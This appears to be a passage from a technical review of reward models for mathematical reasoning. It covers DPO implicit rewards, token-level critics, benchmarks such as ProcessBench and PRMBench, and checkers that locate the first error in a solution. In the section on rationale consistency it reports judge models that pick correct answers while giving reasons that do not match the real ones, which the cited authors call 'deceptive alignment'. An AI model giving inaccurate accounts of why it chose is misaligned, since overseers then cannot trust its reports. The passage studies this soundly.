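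The theory asks how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other answer y. Suppose training leaves the hidden states fixed. For the explicit model,

change in r(y) = ηc × h(y) · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))

where h is the hidden state after an answer, η is the learning rate and c is the same kind of weight as in the DPO gradient. The score of y rises if its hidden state is more like that of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The formula doesn't include the tokens themselves. Since hidden states tend to encode meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred answer should gain too.

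For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, with coefficients like those in the theory behind the CHES score. A coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same, and often negative when they differ but each would fit in the other's place, as in a paraphrase.

Suppose a model answers with a single token, giving "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.35, "No" 0.1 and "Nope" 0.05, and training prefers "Yes" to "No". With fixed hidden states, a small step raises the logit of "Yes" by s, lowers that of "No" by s, and leaves those of "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall by (0.5 − 0.1)s = 0.4s. Their implicit rewards start at zero and stay equal however long training lasts, so the model learns nothing about which of the two is better.

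Razin and colleagues prove this in general for one-token answers. On pairs of tokens that don't appear in the training data, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50%, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if its hidden states separate the two kinds of answer.

Their experiments trained all the parameters, so the hidden states could change. In the first experiment, the prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which were always preferred, and four that disagreed. Four small models learned to rank these answers perfectly with either explicit or implicit rewards. On paraphrases of these answers, the explicit reward models were right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training had lowered the implicit models' scores for reworded agreeing answers below their scores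 for disagreeing ones.

The results of larger tests were more mixed. The table shows how often each kind of model ranked a pair correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New examples from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
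| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New examples from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the most worrying for corrections in mathematics. The implicit models, whose rewards are more sensitive to wording, ranked right and wrong solutions almost perfectly in one collection and hardly better than chance in another, while the explicit models ranked them accurately in both. In the third row, however, the implicit models did ten points better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

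The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit model does worse because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained Pythia-1B on graphs, where the preferred answer was a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected answer was a route that doesn't. The implicit model picked the right route for 99.3% of new graphs, slightly more often than the explicit model, but it never wrote a correct one. This is possible because, by their theorem, a model can score right answers above wrong ones by a margin δ without the total probability of right answers growing by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). When δ and β are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7, so right answers with a combined probability of one in a million could stay below three in a million.

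A developer therefore can't infer from good rankings that the model will now write the 3. None of these experiments measured whether a model locates the wrong token, but they suggest that a policy giving the 7 a low score in one layout of the factorisation may not do so when the solution writes "seven" or lists the factors in a sentence.

### Looking for an inserted error

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to a direct test, though not with DPO. They trained a critic, a second model that gives each token a probability D of belonging to a good solution. The token's reward is log(D/(1 − D)). The good examples were expert solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reached the expert's answer. The bad examples were the policy's other solutions and expert solutions that the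 researchers had corrupted, for example by changing a number or replacing a plus with a minus.

Each token gets the label of its whole solution, as in an outcome reward model. But an expert solution and its corrupted copy are nearly identical. Up to the corruption, the critic is trained on the same tokens after the same text, once labelled good and once labelled bad. If it were trained only on that pair, its best prediction for those tokens would be 0.5, which gives a reward of zero. From the corrupted token on, the corrupted text has only the bad label, so the reward should drop there and stay low.

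To test this, Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions to GSM8K problems and changed one number or operator in each, leaving the final answer unchanged. They found the token where the reward fell most from the previous token and counted a hit if it was close to the change. A version of the critic trained on every fifteenth token gives scores only for blocks of text. The table shows hit rates, with the rate expected by chance in brackets.

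| Critic's base model | Every token, within 1 | Every token, within 7 | Blocks of 15 tokens, within 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) | 65.5% (52.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) | 86.1% (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) | 78.9% (52.9%) |

The paper's headline figure is 86.1%, but chance alone would give 56.0%. The first column is more impressive because two of the three critics put the sharpest drop within one token of the error in over 60% of cases, about five times the chance rate. The final answer was still right, so the critics can't have relied on it to locate the error.

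These results are good evidence that labels on whole solutions can teach a model where an error begins. They show less clearly how far that ability extends, because the critics had trained on the same kinds of corruption that the test used. The paper also doesn't compare the critics with a baseline that picks the least likely token in each solution. That baseline might score well too, since any competent language model would give 23 a low probability after "5 × 4 =". For errors that a model made by itself, the paper offers only examples. In one, the reward drops at the first wrong step and stays low afterwards.

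Superficial cues are a problem here too. In a smaller experiment, a critic only had to tell expert solutions from the policy's own, and its rewards had a correlation of 0.18 with correctness. Treating matching answers as good examples raised this to 0.47, and adding the corruptions raised it to 0.54. The corruptions also reduced the rewards' correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11.

When Fanconi and colleagues used the critic to train a policy, rewarding every token usually worked worse than giving one reward at the end. Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% on GSM8K with token rewards and 85.8% with a single final reward. But the method averages the token rewards over each solution and, like ordinary GRPO, gives every token the same advantage. The experiment therefore shows only that the average of many noisy scores can be a poor reward, not that token-level credit fails.

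### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasons before they choose an answer, which gives another way to see what they blame. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how well these reasons match those of human experts. They started from a data set in which people had explained their preferences, and had GPT-5 break each explanation into separate, specific points, keeping examples with three to seven. The model under test lists five reasons and then chooses. Another language model matches its reasons with the human points and gives each match a score from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so one vague remark can't cover several. The measure, called rationale consistency, is

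rationale consistency = average of (total score of the best matching / number of human points)

In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, telling people to play in advance to relieve stress. People preferred the second of two answers, noting that the first uses hashtags, breaks the length limit and never names the game, and that the second leaves out "in advance". OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer. o3 found three of these four points, while o3-mini found none and instead cited the second answer's emoji and its statement that the advertisements were under 100 characters.

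Across the whole benchmark, the two models chose about equally well, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 0.4. The scores hardly depended on which model did the matching, and the models ranked similarly on a separate set of creative-writing examples with different annotators.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model's reasons are wrong. The measure counts how many of the human points a model finds, so a valid reason that no annotator thought of adds nothing to the score. A judge that gives five reasons when there are seven human points can score at most 0.71, even if every reason is valid. Wang and colleagues call a right choice with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model pretending to share its developers' goals. Their test gives no evidence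 of pretence. A model's written reasons may also differ from what produced its choice.

They then trained a reward model with GRPO, rewarding it with a score for its reasons if it chose correctly and 0 if it didn't. The score is higher when the reasons that match human points come first. If there are four human points and the model's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42, while matches in fourth and fifth place give (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. Rationale consistency declined with training on the choice alone, but rewarding both raised it from 25% to 37%. Learning the reasons apparently helped with the choices too, since accuracy on two benchmarks was 3 and 7 points higher than with training on the choice alone.

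Near-identical pairs give a reward model fewer irrelevant differences to rely on. The two factorisations of 1092 don't differ in tone, layout or use of emoji, so the model can't base its preference on those. It could still use the final answer, 25 or 22, without detecting the incorrect line. Cutting both solutions off after the factorisation would prevent this.

### What would count as learning the location

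No experiment described here tests a DPO-trained model on new kinds of error at known positions while controlling for surprise. A developer could run such a test fairly simply by training a model on near-identical pairs with wrong factors, then taking correct solutions to new problems and inserting one error of a different kind into each, such as a wrong sum or a lost minus sign. Errors that are false as soon as they appear, as in 2 + 3 + 7 + 13 = 24, would help because the deciding token and the error token would then usually be the same, leaving no dispute about which one the model should blame.

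The first control uses the same text in a context where it is correct. The line 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13 is wrong for 1092 but right for 2548. A model that gives the 7s low scores after both numbers has learned to avoid a string of digits, while one that gives them low scores only after 1092 has learned something about factorisation.

The test needs a control for surprise, since a token may score low only because it is unusual. For every inserted error, the developer could insert a true but unusual token elsewhere, chosen so that the reference model gives both the same probability. If both score equally low after training, the scores reflect rarity rather than error. The trained scores should also find more errors than picking the token with the lowest probability under the reference model. Training another model on the same pairs with random labels would show how much of the pattern comes from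 training on the text, regardless of the labels. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would show whether the blame stays on the same token.

Rewording the solutions would test for the weakness that Razin and colleagues found. Asking the model to name the wrong step, as in the benchmark ProcessBench, would test a separate ability, because a model might describe an error that doesn't show up in its token scores.

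None of this needs rollouts. Scoring 1,000 altered solutions takes 1,000 passes of the policy and 1,000 of the reference model for each checkpoint. With that many solutions, a hit rate near 50% could be estimated to within about three percentage points.

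## Whether models can find the first error

A more direct test than computing token scores is to ask a model where a solution goes wrong. The model reads a problem and a numbered solution, then names the earliest wrong step or answers that there is none. Suppose the solution to the divisor problem has three steps:

1. The divisors of 500 add up to 1092.
2. 1092 = 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13.
3. The distinct primes add up to 2 + 7 + 13 = 22.

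The right answer is step 2. Step 3 gives a wrong result but adds correctly, so people could disagree about whether it is an error. Asking only for the first error avoids that dispute.

Early models were bad at finding the first error in a solution. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. In one solution, the model drops the word "hypochlorite" from its list at step 4. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. The best of five models, GPT-4, gave the right answer in only 52.9% of cases.

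Tyen and colleagues tested correction separately by removing everything from the first mistake onward and having PaLM 2 write a different step there and finish the solution. Averaged over the five tasks, this fixed 28% of the solutions with wrong final answers, compared with 14% when PaLM 2 restarted from a random step.

Using the error's location helped, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. PaLM 2 wasn't told about its mistake and only got another try from the last good step, whereas a random restart could begin after the mistake and leave it in place. On the much harder problems that Yang and colleagues used to test InT, retrying from just before the wrong step didn't help at all.

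### ProcessBench

The standard test is now *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which draws on four collections of mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school (GSM8K) to olympiad level (Omni-MATH). Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, then divided all the solutions into steps of similar size. One problem asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, and gets 28 instead of 152.

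Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error with access to the reference solution. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of five annotators agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed only 48% of the time. Some labels are therefore probably debatable, and the discarded solutions may include many of the hardest cases.

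The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, and its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The formula penalises a model that is good at only one of the two. Llama-3.3-70B found 28.2% of the errors in Omni-MATH solutions and accepted 90.5% of the correct ones, which gives an F1 of 43.0, although the plain average is 59.4.

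Annotators also found a faulty step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. A model that only checks the final answer would therefore miss many errors on hard problems.

### PRMBench

Unlike ProcessBench, *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes kinds of error. GPT-4o inserted eight kinds, including redundant steps, contradictions and missing conditions, into correct solutions from PRM800K. A ninth category contains only correct solutions, to test whether models reject unfamiliar methods. The 6,216 cases have labels on every step, so a model must also judge the steps after the first error. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved just over 92% of the changes.

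On a scale where random guessing scores 50, people scored 83.8 and the best model scored 68.8. Some reward models rarely marked a step as wrong. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of the wrong ones.

The category closest to a near-identical pair contains statements that GPT-4o subtly altered so that they still look right. People scored 82.1 on these, and the best model in the original study scored 71.2. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 75.2, and 74.6 overall, for a 14-billion-parameter checker that writes an analysis before judging each step.

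The GPRM models had some advantages on this test. Their training data included errors that another language model had inserted, as PRMBench does. It also included some of PRM800K, the dataset from which Song and colleagues built PRMBench. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison because of this overlap. The overlap probably matters little here, because the 4-billion-parameter GPRM model scored 72.9 before training on PRM800K and 73.9 afterwards.

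### A checker trained only on final answers

Training a checker usually requires step labels from people, rollouts or a stronger model. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains one without them, using a method called TIPS. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step right or wrong, and then judges whether the answer is correct. Its reward is 1 if this last judgment is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO then applies the same advantage to the whole response, including the unchecked step labels.

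Checking steps carefully should lead to better judgments of the answer, so rewarding those judgments should also reinforce the checking. In one example, a solution evaluates 0 raised to a very large power as 1, based on the rule that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. The model detects that the solution has swapped the base and the exponent, and classifies the answer as wrong.

Fan and colleagues trained on 3,200 solutions. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench.

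| Checker | Source of training labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | None, prompted only | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Final answers | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompted only | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None, prompted only | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a stronger model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
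| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | Final answers | 84.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| GPRM-14B | A stronger model and people | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None, prompted only | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None, prompted only | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| AutoPSV, 197,000 solutions | Final answers | 63.6 | 34.8 | 45.3 |
| ImplicitPRM, 197,000 solutions | Final answers | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 |

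A model with 4 billion parameters finds first errors better than much larger ones, and o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scores highest. Size and release date are therefore not the most important factors. The comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

The thinking model's gain of 25 points probably overstates how much it learned about finding errors. Before training, it solved 80% of AIME 2026 problems, so it could very likely already follow grade-school solutions. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format or what counts as an error. In a test of choosing the best of eight solutions, training raised its accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

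AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM also learn from final answers, but they score steps without writing out reasoning. ImplicitPRM's score is a log-ratio of the same kind as DPO's implicit reward. Fan and colleagues retrained both methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with about 60 times as much data as TIPS, and both still did worse than the untrained model when it was prompted to reason. Fan and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods failed because their scores don't rest on an explicit analysis of the steps.

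An experiment with TIPS supports this. When the model had to output its labels directly, training raised F1 by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first. However, the direct labels hardly varied between attempts, so GRPO had little to compare, which may have limited the gain as much as the lack of reasoning did. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still finds step labels particularly important for ProcessBench, though its checker assigns each step a probability.

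Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what the written reasoning must contain:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning Z provides about the true step labels Y. D indicates whether the final answer is right, and R is what the model represents before it starts to reason. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about D at that point. The second is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability Pₑ, the model's error rate in judging answers. The third is the uncertainty about D that would remain if the step labels were known.

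If right and wrong answers are equally likely at first, the model misjudges 10% of them, and the step labels determine the outcome, then the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits, whereas identifying one wrong step among ten equally likely ones takes 3.3 bits. A model could satisfy the bound by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without looking at the steps. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the model learns to locate errors.

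In practice, a model doesn't always learn to find the first error. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at judging the answer, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. A model can also locate the error correctly but explain it wrongly. Two annotators examined 60 solutions that the trained Instruct model had checked. It had found the first error in 47, but had explained it correctly in only 38 of those.

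Transfer was weaker for agents, which carry out tasks with tools. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), TIPS raised the thinking model's accuracy in finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues suggest that agents often fail because they omit an action, which leaves no wrong step to find. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, a stronger model, judged 81.6% of the steps correctly but found only 65.8% of the first errors.

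Such accuracies should be compared with a baseline. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of agents' attempts at scientific tasks, always naming the first step would locate 68.1% of the first errors. The same strategy would score zero on ProcessBench, because it would reject every correct solution.

### Where the error began

A checker that reads a solution in order and stops at the first step it rejects may stop too late. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the origin of an error as the step that introduces it, which can come before the step where a checker first detects a problem. In the divisor solution, a checker that didn't multiply out the factors might accept step 2, then reject step 3 because 22 is the wrong answer.

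Their method, PRO, uses an existing language model without further training:

1. For each step, the model judges whether it follows from the earlier text and whether it properly supports the next step.
2. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, the model splits it and the next step into smaller parts and checks again.
3. The first step that still fails becomes a suspect. The model shortlists up to five possible origins, rewrites each one, checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and chooses among them.

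Wang and colleagues compared PRO with GoV, which checks only forwards. They used the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and 450 medical solutions, half of which contained an inserted error. Each cell gives the percentage of first errors found, then the percentage of correct solutions accepted.

| Language model | GSM8K: GoV | GSM8K: PRO | Medical: GoV | Medical: PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1 / 94.8 | 68.1 / 94.3 | 27.6 / 81.8 | 40.0 / 71.1 |
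| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0 / 97.4 | 76.8 / 90.7 | 28.9 / 80.4 | 38.2 / 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7 / 95.3 | 80.7 / 95.3 | 33.8 / 59.1 | 42.2 / 48.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6 / 93.3 | 70.5 / 92.8 | 12.4 / 88.4 | 27.1 / 86.7 |

On GSM8K, PRO found at most 12 more of the 207 errors, and F1 changed by about one point or less. The flawed solutions average only about five steps, so few steps separate an error from its effects. On the medical solutions, F1 rose by 2 to 19 points, though PRO also rejected more correct solutions. In a third test, on sums arranged in a triangle, PRO went from 1 point behind GoV to 10 points ahead as the triangles got deeper. This fits the idea that the first error is harder to find in long chains, although GoV also had more room for improvement on the deeper triangles.

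The paper's main example is less convincing. A solution about a boy with type 1 diabetes makes an unsupported causal claim in step 2 and refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells" instead of "insulin-producing" ones in step 5. PRO picks step 2, which matches the label, and GoV picks step 5. But furosemide is a diuretic, and it is hard to see how the claim in step 2 could have led to that word, so these look like two separate errors.

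Looking ahead isn't enough by itself either. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-32B, PRO found 44.9% of the errors without its final stage, fewer than the 56.3% it found with none of its three stages.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit from seeing later steps. Without them, the supervised version of GPRM-4B fell from 72.3 to 56.3 on ProcessBench, though having been trained with those steps visible may have contributed to the drop. Their explanation is nearly the opposite of Wang and colleagues'. They argue that a checker that can't see later steps often stops too early because it mistakes an odd but harmless detour for an error.

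None of this shows that the benchmarks mark the wrong steps. Wang and colleagues score PRO against the existing labels, so their results don't test whether the labels are right. ProcessBench's annotators could read the whole solution and had to mark the earliest error, but they may have missed an early one that looked plausible. When researchers insert an error, they know which step they changed, though the change may not have made that step wrong.

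Labels that mark the first error too late would do more harm in training than in testing, because a reward model would learn to accept the step that caused the error. PRM800K cuts off its flawed solutions at the first step marked wrong, so a model trained on them can't learn to use later evidence. Zhang and colleagues had to generate the missing endings.

Some benchmarks define the start of an error differently. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), annotators mark the earliest recoverable step at which intervening could plausibly have prevented the later failure. This step can be a premature assumption that later leads to failure, which is closer to a deciding token than to an error token. A checker could do well under one definition and badly under the other.

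### Finding, avoiding and correcting errors

A high score on ProcessBench shows that a model can find errors in a text it is given, but not that it avoids the same errors when it writes or improves when someone points them out. Fan and colleagues tested the link between finding errors and solving problems. The first two columns give the percentage of competition problems solved, averaged over four attempts.

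| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3 | 36.4 | 63.8 |
| The same, trained to solve problems | 55.8 | 33.3 | 62.8 |
| The same, trained with TIPS | 53.3 | 31.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.0 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| The same, trained with TIPS | 80.8 | 54.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 86.7 | 74.2 | 80.3 |

Learning to find errors hardly changed how well the models solved problems, which is good evidence that error-finding can improve without problem-solving. It is less clear whether problem-solving can improve without error-finding, because training the models to solve problems barely made them better at it, with one score rising and the other falling by about 3 points. A fair test would need a model that had become much better at solving problems.

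A good checker can still help another model write solutions. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B propose eight candidates for each next step and used GPRM-4B to choose among them. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 55.0%, compared with 48.0% for taking the most common answer from eight full solutions. But GPRM judges a step using the steps after it, so the system first had to complete every candidate, which took 72% more tokens than judging the steps alone. Some of the gain may come from these completions, which show how each candidate turned out. When GPRM-4B only chose among eight finished solutions, accuracy was 50.1%. Song and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between models' PRMBench scores and how well they chose among eight solutions.

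*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating mistakes in students' work even when given the reference solution. InT relies on the model to compare an attempt with a reference solution, so a model with this weakness would often correct the wrong step.

Which ability holds a model back depends on the task. In Yakovleva and colleagues' draft-and-revise experiment, finding the fault was the larger obstacle, since most of the revisions the model attempted worked. On Yang and colleagues' olympiad problems, the model mostly failed even with a better step in place, presumably because it couldn't do the rest of the mathematics.
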